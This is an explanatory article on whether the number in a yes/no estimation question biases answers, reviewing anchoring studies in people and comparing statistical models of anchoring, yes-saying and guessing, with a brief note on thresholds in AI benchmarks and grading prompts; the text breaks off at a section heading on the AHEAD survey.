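# Does the number in a yes/no estimation question bias the answer? Threshold anchoring in people and language models

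## Yes/no questions that contain a number

A yes/no estimation question names a number, the threshold (T), and asks whether some quantity lies above or below it. For example, in "Is the Mississippi River longer than 2,000 miles?", T is 2,000 miles. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack call this a comparative question in *Anchoring effect*. They call "How long is the Mississippi River?" an absolute question, because the answer is the quantity itself.

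People who have just considered a number usually give estimates closer to it than people who have not, sometimes even when the number is uninformative. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the number an anchor. If a threshold acts as an anchor, a comparative question may change the opinion it was meant to record.

The 2,000 in the Mississippi question could do this at three points. It could change the yes/no answer, the probability a respondent gives that the river is longer than 2,000 miles, and the estimate a respondent gives when then asked how long the river is. Nearly all research on anchoring concerns the later estimate, and the results do not necessarily apply to the answer or the probability.

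An effect on the yes/no answer is the hardest of these to define, because the answer should depend on T. Far more people will say "yes" when asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 70 miles than when asked whether it is longer than 2,000, and that difference is not a bias. Detecting a bias requires a baseline. Suppose 100 people who have seen no threshold estimate the river's length (these are unprompted estimates), and 15 of them put it above 2,000 miles. If 25 people in a second, similar group of 100 answer "yes" when asked whether it is longer than 2,000 miles (the comparative question), then something about the question has raised the share above the threshold from 15% to 25%.

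A bias in the answers need not come from the number. Yes-saying, which survey researchers also call acquiescence, is a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. It raises the share of answers above the threshold when the wording is "longer than 2,000 miles" and lowers it when the wording is "shorter than 2,000 miles", so reversing the wording helps to reveal it.

### The wheel of fortune

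Most anchoring experiments follow a two-question procedure from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Tversky and Kahneman asked people about various percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each one, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether this number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. The median estimate for the African countries was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this difference.

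The 25 and the 45 are median answers to the absolute question. Participants answered the comparative question first, but its purpose was to make them attend to the number, as Chapman and Johnson (2000) explain in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, and the published result does not depend on their answers to it. Readers also cannot work out the yes/no answers from the medians. Suppose a participant would have guessed 30% without the wheel and guesses 40% after seeing 65. The estimate has moved by ten points, but both figures are below 65, so the participant would call the true percentage lower than the wheel's number in either case.

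The same 1974 article contains a less famous experiment that does concern probabilities. It used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, members of one group named either a value they thought had a 90% chance of exceeding the truth or a value with a 10% chance of doing so. A second group received the medians of these values and stated the odds that each one exceeded the truth. If it makes no difference whether people supply the value or the odds, the second group should have given the first group's odds of 9 to 1. Their median odds were 3 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 75% rather than 90%.

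An anchoring threshold would produce this result. If a stated value pulls a person's best guess toward it, the value ends up nearer the middle of the range that person thinks possible, and the odds they give move closer to even. But Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people may start from 50-50, a natural default for any probability, and adjust too little from there. In that case, the number in the question would not bias the answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

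The format of a question matters for calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance will happen. In the 1974 experiment, events that the first group had defined as 10% likely came true 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. Events to which the second group gave 34% on average came true 26% of the time, so this group erred toward caution. The second group, which was shown a number, was better calibrated, with a gap of 8 percentage points against 14 for the first.

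### Measuring the pull

The wheel study compared people who had seen a low number with people who had seen a high one, but it did not show how far each group's estimates had moved from what they would have been without a number. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added that baseline. They asked 156 psychology students at Berkeley to estimate 15 uncertain quantities. One group, which they called the calibration group (a use of the word unrelated to the one above), saw no thresholds. They then set two thresholds for each quantity, at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. Two other groups answered a comparative question with one of these thresholds before estimating the same quantity.

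Choosing thresholds by percentile lets the researchers compare answers about different quantities. A number that is absurdly high for one quantity may be reasonable for another, and miles cannot be averaged with births per day. Thresholds chosen by percentile are about equally extreme relative to what similar people believe. The researchers can also convert any later estimate into its rank among the unprompted ones and pool the results.

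Their measure of size, the anchoring index, divides the movement in the median estimates by the distance between the thresholds:

anchoring index = (median after high T − median after low T) / (high T − low T)

An index of 0 means the thresholds made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians moved as far apart as the thresholds.

For the length of the Mississippi, the low threshold was 70 miles, the 15th percentile of the students' unprompted estimates, and the high threshold was 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 800 miles unprompted, 300 after the low threshold and 1,500 after the high one. The index is therefore (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70), or about 0.62. For the African countries in the wheel study, the same calculation gives 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

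If each judgment moves a fixed fraction α, called the pull weight, of the way to the threshold, the two medians differ by α times the distance between the thresholds, so the index equals α. An unprompted median also makes it possible to calculate the pull weight for each threshold separately. The high threshold moved the Mississippi median by 700 of the 1,200 miles between 800 and 2,000, a pull weight of 0.58. The low threshold moved it by 500 of 730 miles, a pull weight of 0.68. A single weight of about 0.6 fits this item fairly well.

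A threshold can move estimates closer to the truth. The Mississippi is roughly 2,300 miles long, so the students who saw the high threshold ended up closer to the correct length than those who saw no threshold. The index measures only how far a number moves estimates, and whether they become more or less accurate depends on where the number lies.

The percentile method also provides a baseline for testing whether the number biases the yes/no answer. If T is at the 85th percentile of the unprompted estimates and naming it has no effect, about 15% of people should say the quantity is above T. Jacowitz and Kahneman made this comparison and reported an anchoring-like bias in the first judgment as well as in the later estimate. Few later researchers checked the first judgment for bias.

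### Does the classic result hold up?

The effect on later estimates has replicated better than most findings of its age. The largest direct test was part of the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*). The test used four of the Berkeley quantities: the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, the number of babies born per day in the United States and the distance from San Francisco to New York. The effect was statistically significant for all four in every sample. It ranged from 1.17 standard deviations for the distance to 2.42 for the births, compared with an average of 0.93 in the original study.

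The replication dropped the comparative question. Participants read a true statement, for instance that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or less than 6,000, and then gave an estimate. The replication therefore confirms that numbers pull later estimates, but it contains no yes/no answers, and a true statement gives people information that a question does not. Its larger effect sizes also do not mean a stronger pull. The original figure is an average over 15 quantities from a different design, and an effect size in standard deviations grows whenever estimates become less scattered. For the height of Everest, with thresholds of 2,000 and 45,500 feet, the Berkeley medians of 8,000 and 42,550 feet give an index of 0.79, while the replication's means of 11,800 and 34,500 feet give 0.52.

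Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) pooled 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people from 96 studies, some of them unpublished, in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*. They found no difference in the anchoring effect between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with and without preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before collecting data). They also found no evidence that susceptibility is a stable trait, meaning that people swayed by the number on one item were not reliably swayed on the next. The dataset records whether a study asked a comparative question and what participants later estimated, but not how they answered the comparative question, so it cannot show whether the number biased their yes/no answers.

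The newest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, is much larger, with 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Schley and Weingarten detected extensive publication bias, which fits poorly with the null comparison in the open dataset, but the average stayed large after they corrected for it. Sampling error could not account for almost 94% of the variation between results, so 0.825 is a poor forecast for any particular question.

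Some of that variation has a pattern. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or absent effects for numbers that people merely happened to see, numbers on a different dimension from the estimate, and random numbers. The last finding is a problem for the wheel-of-fortune demonstration, which appeals because its number is random. It gives less reason to think that thresholds in ordinary questions have little effect, because question writers seldom pick them at random. Such a threshold is on the same dimension as the estimate, the respondent has to compare it with the quantity, and it looks as though somebody chose it for a reason.

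Researchers disagree about whether more extreme numbers have larger effects. Mussweiler and colleagues describe anchoring as unaffected by how extreme the number is, and cite an experiment in which an impossible 140 years still raised estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, reports larger effects for more extreme anchors. In an experiment on the selling prices of lotteries, Chapman and Johnson found an effect with anchors up to 28 times a lottery's expected value, but it was proportionally smaller for the most extreme anchors. Part of the disagreement may be about units. A remote threshold can shift estimates by more miles or dollars than a near one and still have a lower index, because the index divides the shift by a distance that also grows.

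### Where threshold questions occur

Surveys on public spending often ask whether the respondent would pay a stated sum. Chapman and Johnson describe a study by Kahneman and Knetsch in which Toronto residents said whether they would pay $25, or in another version $200, to clean up certain lakes and keep their fish. Some then estimated what the average resident would contribute. Their mean estimates were $14 after the $25 question and $36 after the $200 question, an index of about 0.13 when computed from means. Others instead estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and the two versions gave 24% and 29%, which the researchers did not count as an anchoring effect. The weak effect on percentages is a reason to doubt that findings about estimates carry over directly to probabilities, since a threshold in miles or dollars is also on a different scale from a probability in percent.

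Forecasting questions often take the same form, because a forecast needs a clear condition for being right or wrong. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, an analyst can ask an expert for the value that the Dow Jones average has a 90% chance of staying below, or can name a value and ask for the chance that the average will exceed it. The two procedures are formally equivalent, but only the second gives the expert a threshold.

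Benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare AI models, can use thresholds for a similar reason. A program can mark "yes" or "no" against a known figure without deciding how close an estimate must be to count as correct, and it can check whether a model's stated probabilities are calibrated. Automated grading, in which one language model judges another's output, is a newer use. The grading model's instruction, called the evaluator prompt, may contain a number, as in "Does this answer deserve more than 7 out of 10?" The yes or no may decide whether the output passes, and often nobody then asks the grading model for a numerical estimate, which is what the classic experiments measured.

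## How a threshold could change a yes/no answer

Moving someone's estimate part of the way toward the threshold does not change their yes/no answer. If a threshold of 500 draws their estimate 40% of the way toward it, from 430 to 458, they still answer "no" to "Is it more than 500?" But Jacowitz and Kahneman found a bias in their students' yes/no answers, so the question must influence people in some other way.

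### The fixed-point model

Let Y be a person's unprompted estimate, α the pull weight, and Y* the estimate after the person has seen the threshold T. The pull is then

Y* = (1 − α)Y + αT

Subtracting T from both sides gives Y* − T = (1 − α)(Y − T). For any pull weight below 1, the factor (1 − α) is positive, so Y* lies on the same side of T as Y. The pull moves the estimate closer to the threshold but doesn't change the yes/no answer, which depends only on which side of T the estimate is on.

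Economists call this the fixed-point model, because an estimate that already equals T doesn't move. They used it for surveys that ask whether a respondent would pay a stated sum, then ask again with a higher sum after a "yes" or a lower one after a "no". Researchers had noticed that the first and follow-up answers implied different distributions of willingness to pay. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, examined whether this could happen because the first sum pulls people's valuations toward it before the second question. They estimated a pull weight of 0.36 (standard error 0.14) for improvements in water quality, as van Soest and Hurd (2004) report in *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data*.

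That figure describes how one threshold affects the answer to the next question. In the fixed-point model, this effect can turn a "no" into a "yes". The person whose unprompted estimate was 430 says "no" to 500, and their estimate moves to 458. When next asked whether the quantity is more than 450, they say "yes" instead of "no". The threshold of 500 did not affect their first answer. Van Soest and Hurd conclude that researchers can take the answer to the first question at face value if a fixed-point pull is the only source of error.

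The same formula can describe the effect on a later estimate. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay for Health*, surveyed 1,494 people in Spain. Respondents chose between their own life and one with perfect health but 12.5%, 25% or 50% less consumption. They made a second such choice, then stated the lowest level of consumption at which they would accept the healthier life. The pull of the first threshold on this last estimate was between 0.29 and 0.43, depending on the statistical model. Burone and Leitner list values of 0.54, 0.63 and 0.65 from earlier studies. They also note that Herriges and Shogren's 0.36 applied only to people who used the water for recreation, and that local residents showed no such bias. The examples below use a pull weight of 0.4, which is moderate compared with these estimates.

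*A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up* (Lechner, Rozan and Laisney, 2003) assumes that the first sum changes a respondent's valuation just before they answer the first question. This timing alone does not explain how the threshold could change the answer, because if the whole valuation moves according to the formula above, it stays on the same side of the threshold whether it moves before or after the answer.

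### When the centre moves and the spread does not

The remaining models are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose unprompted estimates follow a normal distribution with mean μ = 400 and standard deviation σ = 100, and the threshold is again 500. The share above the threshold is

p = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Here z is 1 and p is 15.9%, the share to expect if the question has no effect.

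With a pull weight of 0.4, the fixed-point model moves the mean from 400 to 440. It also reduces the standard deviation from 100 to 60, since two estimates that were 100 apart are now 60 apart. The threshold is now 60 above the mean, which is still one standard deviation, so the share of estimates above it stays at 15.9%.

The share changes if the mean moves to 440 but the standard deviation remains 100. The threshold is then only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and

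P(more) = 1 − Φ((1 − α)(T − μ)/σ)

gives 27.4%. This is the shift model.

Estimates could stay spread out after the threshold pulls them, because some of the variation in answers arises later. The fixed-point model treats each person's estimate as a settled number, but someone with only a vague idea of the quantity might say 380 on one occasion and 470 on another. If a threshold of 500 moves the centre of this person's beliefs from 400 to 440, and they answer from whichever estimate comes to mind, that estimate is more likely to be above 500 than it would have been without the pull.

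Real answers probably contain both kinds of variation. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of the part already present before the pull, and σ₂ that of the part that arises after it, then

P(more) = 1 − Φ((1 − α)(T − μ) / √((1 − α)²σ₁² + σ₂²))

Setting σ₂ to zero gives the fixed-point model, and setting σ₁ to zero gives the shift model. If each part accounts for half of the variance in the example, the share above the threshold is 23.3%. The same pull weight can produce any share from 15.9% to 27.4%. Most studies provide a pull weight measured on later estimates, which is not enough to tell how far the yes/no answers have moved.

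### Errors in the comparison

People could also answer wrongly without changing their beliefs at all. Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998), in *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, studied surveys that narrow down an amount of money through a series of yes/no questions, which they call gates. In their model, a respondent compares their belief with T plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Van Soest and Hurd call it the gating model. If the error is normal with standard deviation τ, then

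P(more) = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/√(σ² + τ²))

An error with τ = 133 increases the effective standard deviation in the example from 100 to 167, and the share above the threshold is again 27.4%.

More people have beliefs just below 500 than just above it, so comparison errors turn more "no" answers into "yes" than the reverse. At a threshold of 300, errors turn more "yes" answers into "no", and the share answering "yes" falls from 84.1% to 72.6%. In both cases, the errors increase the share of people giving the less common answer.

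The idea comes from research on perception, in which people misjudge which of two similar sounds is louder or which of two similar lights is brighter. Hurd and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how this applies to a precisely stated number. They explain that the quantity being compared with it may be vague. For instance, someone asked whether their savings exceed $10,000 may be unsure whether a retirement account counts.

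They present this as a model of anchoring, but each question only creates a temporary difficulty with its own error and leaves the person's belief unchanged. If this were the threshold's only effect, a later estimate would not move toward it.

Guessing is a cruder source of error. If a fraction g of respondents answer at random, half of them say "yes", and

P(more) = (1 − g)p + g/2

With a guess rate of one third, 10.6% of all respondents say "yes" because of what they believe and 16.7% by chance, for a total of 27.2%. Van Soest and Hurd use an equivalent formula, in which everyone has the same probability w of giving the wrong answer. Since a guesser is wrong half the time, g = 2w, so a guess rate of one third corresponds to a one-in-six chance of error. A guess is just as likely to be wrong when the threshold is absurd as when it is close to the person's estimate, unlike a comparison error.

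### Yes-saying

In the simplest model of yes-saying, everyone who would otherwise say "no" has the same probability a of saying "yes" instead. When the question is "more than T?", this gives

P(more) = p + a(1 − p)

With a = 0.13, the share in the example rises from 15.9% to 26.8%. Survey estimates of a can be larger. Kanninen (1995) obtained 0.20 for a programme to improve wetlands, according to van Soest and Hurd's companion paper, *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data* (2004).

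The bias grows with the threshold even though a is constant, because yes-saying can only affect people who would otherwise say "no". In the example it adds 2.1 percentage points at a threshold of 300, 10.9 at 500 and 13 at 800. This makes it easy to misread. A researcher who sees almost no bias at a low threshold and a large one at a high threshold might infer that yes-saying and comparison errors offset each other at the low threshold and reinforce each other at the high one. Van Soest and Hurd considered that explanation for their own data before finding that yes-saying alone was sufficient. They tested it with a formula that allows for yes-saying and wrong answers together:

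P(more) = a + (1 − a)[p(1 − w) + (1 − p)w]

When fitted to first answers about household spending, the model gave a yes-saying probability of 0.17 and a wrong-answer probability of only 0.018. Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005), in *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation surveys*, found strong anchoring and no significant yes-saying. The two findings are compatible because their model covers surveys with follow-up questions, where a pull toward a fixed point can also change answers.

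A constant probability of yes-saying is unrealistic when the threshold is far from what a person believes. Someone who puts the quantity near 100 is less likely to agree that it exceeds 800 than someone who puts it at 780. Van Soest and Hurd's companion paper therefore adds a positive amount to each affected respondent's belief before the comparison, so that people whose beliefs are just below the threshold are the most likely to say "yes" wrongly. *Starting-point bias and respondent uncertainty in dichotomous choice contingent valuation surveys* uses a similar model, treating willingness to pay as an interval. In data from a survey on the Exxon Valdez oil spill, uncertain respondents tended to answer "yes".

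In the running example, suppose everyone thinks any value within 40 of their estimate is possible, and says "yes" whenever the statement in the question could be true. Then everyone with an estimate above 460, or 27.4% of respondents, agrees that the quantity is more than 500. This is the same share as in the shift model.

### Telling the models apart

All of these models predict that about 27% of people will put the quantity above a threshold of 500. Their predictions differ for other thresholds and for the reversed question, "Is it less than 500?". The table gives the percentage of answers that put the quantity above the threshold, using the values of α, τ, g and a from the examples.

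| Model | T = 300 | T = 400 | T = 500 | T = 800 | T = 500, asked as "less than?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, or fixed-point pull | 84.1 | 50.0 | 15.9 | <0.1 | 15.9 |
| Shift, or comparison error | 72.6 | 50.0 | 27.4 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| Guessing | 72.8 | 50.0 | 27.2 | 16.7 | 27.2 |
| Yes-saying, constant probability | 86.2 | 56.5 | 26.8 | 13.0 | 13.8 |
| Yes-saying, only near the threshold | 91.9 | 65.5 | 27.4 | <0.1 | 8.1 |

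A threshold far from people's estimates is the best test for guessing. In the example, almost nobody believes that the quantity exceeds 800, and a shift with a pull weight of 0.4 raises the share of "yes" answers to only 0.8%. With guessing, the share is still 16.7%, because half the guessers say "yes" to any number.

This test assumes that the pull weight does not depend on distance. A pull weight of 0.76 at T = 800 would also produce a share of about 17%, but it would move the mean to about 700, which would show in answers to the absolute question. The test also requires a measured baseline, since real estimates often have longer tails than a normal distribution, and a few people may sincerely believe that the quantity exceeds 800.

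Reversing the wording is the best test for yes-saying, because a shift, a comparison error or a guess affects the share above 500 equally under both wordings. If the probability of yes-saying, a, is constant, it equals the difference between the two shares. In the example, the difference is 26.8% minus 13.8%, or 13 percentage points, so a is 0.13.

Averaging the results from the two wordings removes only part of the bias. In the example, the average is 20.3%, well above the unbiased share of 15.9%. Across the two wordings, yes-saying adds equally to the answers on both sides of the threshold, which has the same effect as guessing at random 13% of the time. If yes-saying is the only bias, dividing the 13.8% from the reversed question by 1 − a, or 0.87, gives the unbiased share.

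A threshold at the median of the unprompted estimates also helps distinguish yes-saying from the other explanations. A shift has no effect there because the threshold is already at the centre of the estimates, and random errors cancel out. Yes-saying still raises the share of yes answers, to 56.5% or 65.5% in the example. The difference is clearer at a low threshold such as 300, where yes-saying raises the share of yes answers while a shift, a comparison error or guessing lowers it.

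No choice of threshold or wording distinguishes the shift model from the gating model in this example. The shift model has less noise than the gating model, but it also shortens the distance to the threshold. The ratio of distance to noise is the same in both models at every threshold if √(σ² + τ²) = σ/(1 − α). The models do differ in what they predict for a later estimate, which should move toward the threshold after a shift but remain unchanged after a comparison error. But a later estimate that has moved does not prove that a shift changed the yes/no answer, because a fixed-point pull could have moved the estimate while a comparison error biased the answer.

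Comparison errors and yes-saying can also be hard to separate when every question has the same wording. Van Soest and Hurd's companion paper treats both as amounts added to a respondent's belief, and the answers provide information only about their sum. All the spending questions in the survey asked whether the amount was "E or more", where E was the threshold, so the two could not be separated by comparing answers to reversed wording.

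### Distributions that look too wide

Survey researchers often want the whole distribution of a quantity, such as household spending or willingness to pay. They can put different thresholds to different groups and work out the distribution from the share above each one. If the shift model is correct, they will recover the right median and too wide a spread. Its formula can be rearranged as

P(more) = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / (σ/(1 − α)))

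which is exactly the share that unbiased respondents would give if their estimates had mean μ and standard deviation σ/(1 − α). With α = 0.4, the apparent standard deviation is 167 when the true one is 100. A researcher looking for the value that 15.9% of people exceed would find it at 567, although the unprompted estimates put it at 500.

The gating model widens the distribution in the same way, to √(σ² + τ²), and Hurd and colleagues call the result a "mean-preserving spread". The mean is preserved on the scale where the errors are symmetric. For sums of money, that is usually a logarithmic scale, on which doubling an amount and halving it are equal steps. Widening the distribution on that scale leaves the median in dollars unchanged but raises the mean in dollars.

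Suppose people's estimates have a median of $400, and the natural logarithms of those estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean estimate is then about $453. If the threshold shifts the centre of the logarithms with a pull weight of 0.4, their apparent standard deviation rises to 0.83, and the mean inferred from the yes/no answers rises by 25%, to about $566. This increase occurs without any tendency to say "yes" or any change in the median.

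The mean rises because the distribution has a long upper tail. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under a curve that plots the share of the distribution above each threshold. A shift adds area at thresholds above the median, where too many people say "yes", and removes area below the median, where too few do. The gain and the loss would be equal in a symmetric distribution, but a long upper tail makes the gain larger.

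Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, found the pattern this would produce. The means they inferred from yes/no answers were systematically higher than the means of open-ended answers, both for willingness to pay and for objective quantities. They attributed the difference to anchoring, but yes-saying would also raise an inferred mean, so we cannot identify the cause from a high mean. The median is more useful because a shift does not change it, whereas constant yes-saying of 13% would raise it from 400 to 419 in the running example.

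### Treating the threshold as a hint

A threshold can also change the probability someone states without changing their yes/no answer. Suppose a respondent thinks the question's writer chose a number near the truth. The 500 is then evidence about the quantity, and a Bayesian respondent should combine it with their prior beliefs, weighting it by its reliability.

In this case, μ = 400 and σ = 100 describe one person's uncertainty instead of the differences between people. Before considering the hint, this person gives a 15.9% chance that the quantity is more than 500. If they treat T as an imprecise measurement of the quantity and give it weight k, their best guess becomes

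(1 − k)μ + kT

This is the fixed-point formula with k in place of α, so the best guess approaches the threshold without crossing it. A person who answers according to their best guess will give the same "yes" or "no" as before.

The hint also makes the person more certain, and their standard deviation falls to σ√(1 − k). If z is the original distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, the new distance is

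(1 − k)(T − μ) / (σ√(1 − k)) = z√(1 − k)

With a weight of k = 0.4, the best guess is 440 and the standard deviation is 77. The probability that the quantity is more than 500 rises from 15.9% to 21.9%. A larger weight would bring this probability closer to 50% but not above it.

When the pull weight is 0.4, the shift and fixed-point models also place the centre at 440, so the three models give different probabilities only because their spreads differ. In the fixed-point model, all of a person's beliefs move toward the threshold in proportion to their distance from it, so the standard deviation falls to 60 and the probability stays at 15.9%. In the shift model, only the centre moves, so the standard deviation stays at 100 and the probability rises to 27.4%. The Bayesian result of 21.9% lies between them. Only the Bayesian model follows from a rule for learning from evidence, so if thresholds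 do carry information, the change from 15.9% to 21.9% is not a mistake.

Van Soest and Hurd argue that no Bayesian model can explain a bias in the first yes/no answer, because treating the threshold as new information will not move a person's best guess past it. That is true if the respondent expects the truth to be about as likely to lie above the threshold as below it. It can fail if they believe, for example, that people ask "Is it more than 500?" mainly about things that are far larger than 500. If their best guess was 400, and they take the question as a sign that the quantity is around 800 and give that sign a weight of 0.4, their best guess rises to 560 and their answer changes from "no" to "yes".

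## What people answer when the question names a number

About 15% of the unprompted estimates were above Jacowitz and Kahneman's high threshold, and about 15% were below their low one. If naming a threshold had no effect, about 15% of the people asked about it should also have placed the quantity beyond it.

Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, call these extreme answers. They found only two earlier studies that reported how common such answers were, and in both they were more common than the unprompted estimates implied. Yes-saying is unlikely to explain the surplus among Jacowitz and Kahneman's students, because they judged whether the threshold was higher or lower than the true value, and neither answer is a "yes".

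### Quiz questions with a baseline

Grau and Bohner repeated the check with more questions. Forty-five people in a pilot study estimated 25 quantities, including the length of the river Elbe, the melting point of iron and the year of the first Beatles LP. Grau and Bohner then set a high and a low threshold for each quantity, half or one standard deviation from the pilot mean. For the Elbe, the pilot estimates had a mean of 393 km and a standard deviation of 300 km, so the high threshold was 543 km for some students and 693 km for others. In a normal distribution, 30.9% of estimates lie beyond a threshold half a standard deviation from the mean, and 15.9% lie beyond a threshold one standard deviation from it.

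In the first study, 106 students at the University of Bielefeld answered questions that offered two directions, such as "Was the first Beatles LP published before or after 1964?" In the second, 78 students answered "yes" or "no". Some read "Is the Elbe longer than 543 kilometers?" and others read the same question with "shorter" in place of "longer".

| Study | Distance of T from pilot mean | Extreme answers expected (%) | Extreme answers observed (%) | α needed (shift) | g needed (guessing) |
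|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "before or after?" | 1 SD | 15.9 | 27.1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 1, "before or after?" | 0.5 SD | 30.9 | 37.5 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2, "yes" or "no" | 1 SD | 15.9 | 33.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 2, "yes" or "no" | 0.5 SD | 30.9 | 40.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The last two columns give the pull weight in the shift model and the guess rate in the guessing model that would each produce the observed percentage. These values come from solving the models' formulas and are not in Grau and Bohner's paper.

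In all four groups, the share of extreme answers was higher than expected, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Yes-saying cannot have caused this surplus in the first study, because nobody could answer "yes". It cannot have caused the surplus in the second study either, which averaged about 13 points. Each mistaken "yes" adds at most one extreme answer, so yes-saying would have had to raise the share of "yes" answers from 50% to at least 63%, but 48.8% of the answers were "yes" and 50.0% were "no".

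Choosing between a shift and guessing is harder. In the first study, the shift model needs almost the same pull weight at both distances, as it should if it is correct, but the guess rate is just as stable. When each model is fitted to the 27.1% at one standard deviation, the shift model predicts 38.0% at half a standard deviation and the guessing model predicts 37.2%. The observed result is 37.5%, with a sampling error of more than one percentage point, so it does not favor either model. A model based on comparison errors fits exactly as well as the shift model.

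Thresholds further out would have distinguished guessing from the other two explanations. At three standard deviations, the fitted shift predicts 3% extreme answers and guessing predicts 17%. The students' later estimates also provide some indirect evidence against plain guessing. If a third of the students had answered at random and then reported what they really believed, about 17% of the later estimates would have contradicted the answers just given, but only 2% did. The guessing model fits this result only if students who guessed then made their estimates agree with the guess.

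### How good is the baseline?

The expected percentages come from a pilot of 45 people and assume that estimates are normally distributed. If the pilot mean for a quantity is too high, fewer people than expected will give estimates above the high threshold and more will give estimates below the low one. Grau and Bohner used both thresholds for every quantity, so most of this error cancels out when they average the results.

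Normality is a doubtful assumption for several of the quantities. The pilot estimates for the Mississippi had a mean of 1,186 km and a standard deviation of 871 km, and since no estimate of a length can be below zero, their distribution probably had a long upper tail. But this skew would make the surplus larger. If the estimates followed a lognormal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, about 12% would lie above the high threshold and 5% below the low one, so the expected share of extreme answers would be about 8% instead of 15.9%. A few wild guesses in the pilot would have a similar effect, because they would inflate the standard deviation and push the thresholds outward.

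A more serious possibility is that opinions varied more among the students in the main studies than among the people in the pilot. This would explain the first study's results without any threshold effect only if the standard deviation of the students' unprompted estimates was about 1.6 times the pilot's, and the second study's only if it was at least twice the pilot's. Grau and Bohner could have ruled this out by collecting unprompted estimates from the same pool of students at the same time, but they did not. Still, differences that large seem unlikely for general-knowledge questions.

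The two studies used the same 25 quantities and the same distances, but extreme answers were more common with the yes/no format, especially at one standard deviation. One possible reason is that students misread the direction of some questions. Someone who believes that the Elbe is 400 km long and reads "shorter" as "longer" will answer "no" to "Is the Elbe shorter than 693 kilometers?", and Grau and Bohner will count this as an extreme answer. "Before or after?" is harder to misread this way. If so, misreading accounts for part of the surplus in the second study, and the first study gives the better estimate of the threshold's effect.

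A much smaller experiment points in the same direction. In *An Anchoring Experiment*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user prase (2011) predicted before collecting any answers that a threshold moves a person's whole range of plausible values, including the part that already lay beyond it. This is the shift model. Of 36 people asked whether the population of the Central African Republic was above or below 20 million, 15 (42%) said above. Of 17 people who estimated the population without a threshold, only 3 (18%) gave a figure above 20 million. When asked whether the highest point in Sweden was above or below 3,500 metres, 9 of 24 people (38%) said above, while 5 of 30 (17%) gave a figure above 3,500 metres when estimating without a threshold.

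Neither difference would be statistically significant alone, and the procedure had weaknesses. Participants assigned themselves to groups by tossing a coin, and several people assigned to estimate freely had already seen a threshold or someone else's estimate. Prase also launched the experiment on 1 April, and later wondered whether everyone had answered seriously. One participant put Sweden's highest point at 5,000 km, but had confused metres with kilometres.

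### Would you pay this much?

Economists have made the same comparison in surveys about how much people value a public good, such as a clean lake. A referendum question asks whether people would pay a stated sum, and is so called because it resembles a vote on a proposal with a known cost. It often gives a higher mean valuation than an open question, which asks how much they would pay.

One explanation is that people answer strategically. Someone who wants the lake cleaned up and does not expect to be billed for the stated sum has a reason to say "yes" whatever the sum is. But people gain nothing by exaggerating a fact, and Green and colleagues found higher means for factual questions too. They therefore considered anchoring a more likely cause than incentives, and judged the referendum format highly vulnerable to it.

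Green and colleagues' main result was that more people accepted a high sum when the question named it than offered that much in answer to an open question. But van Soest and Hurd point out that Green and colleagues found this bias only at high values, where yes-saying would also produce it. If the named number shifted people's estimates toward it, the share of "yes" answers should fall at low values, and Hurd and colleagues describe the evidence for this as inconsistent.

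Factual questions do not settle this dispute, though they settled the one about incentives, because a person can agree too readily that a river is longer than 2,000 miles, just as they can agree too readily to pay $200. Other valuation studies leave the same ambiguity. Van Soest and Hurd mention work by Boyle and colleagues on access to a moose-hunting site, in which too many people accepted the highest sums when asked yes/no questions. Boyle and colleagues attributed this to yes-saying.

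Chance can also create differences between formats. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates*, a 1991 simulation study, started with real answers on payment cards, where respondents had picked a sum from a printed list. It generated 200 sets of yes/no answers by assigning thresholds at random and recording whether each respondent's sum would have led to a "yes". The simulated respondents had no biases, but the valuations still varied widely between sets. A yes/no answer contains much less information than an amount, so the random assignment of thresholds alone can make a small survey's valuation misleading.

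This is a good reason to distrust a single comparison of means. It is a weaker objection to Green and colleagues, who found systematically higher means, because chance should lower the estimates about as often as it raises them.

### Monthly spending in the AHEAD survey

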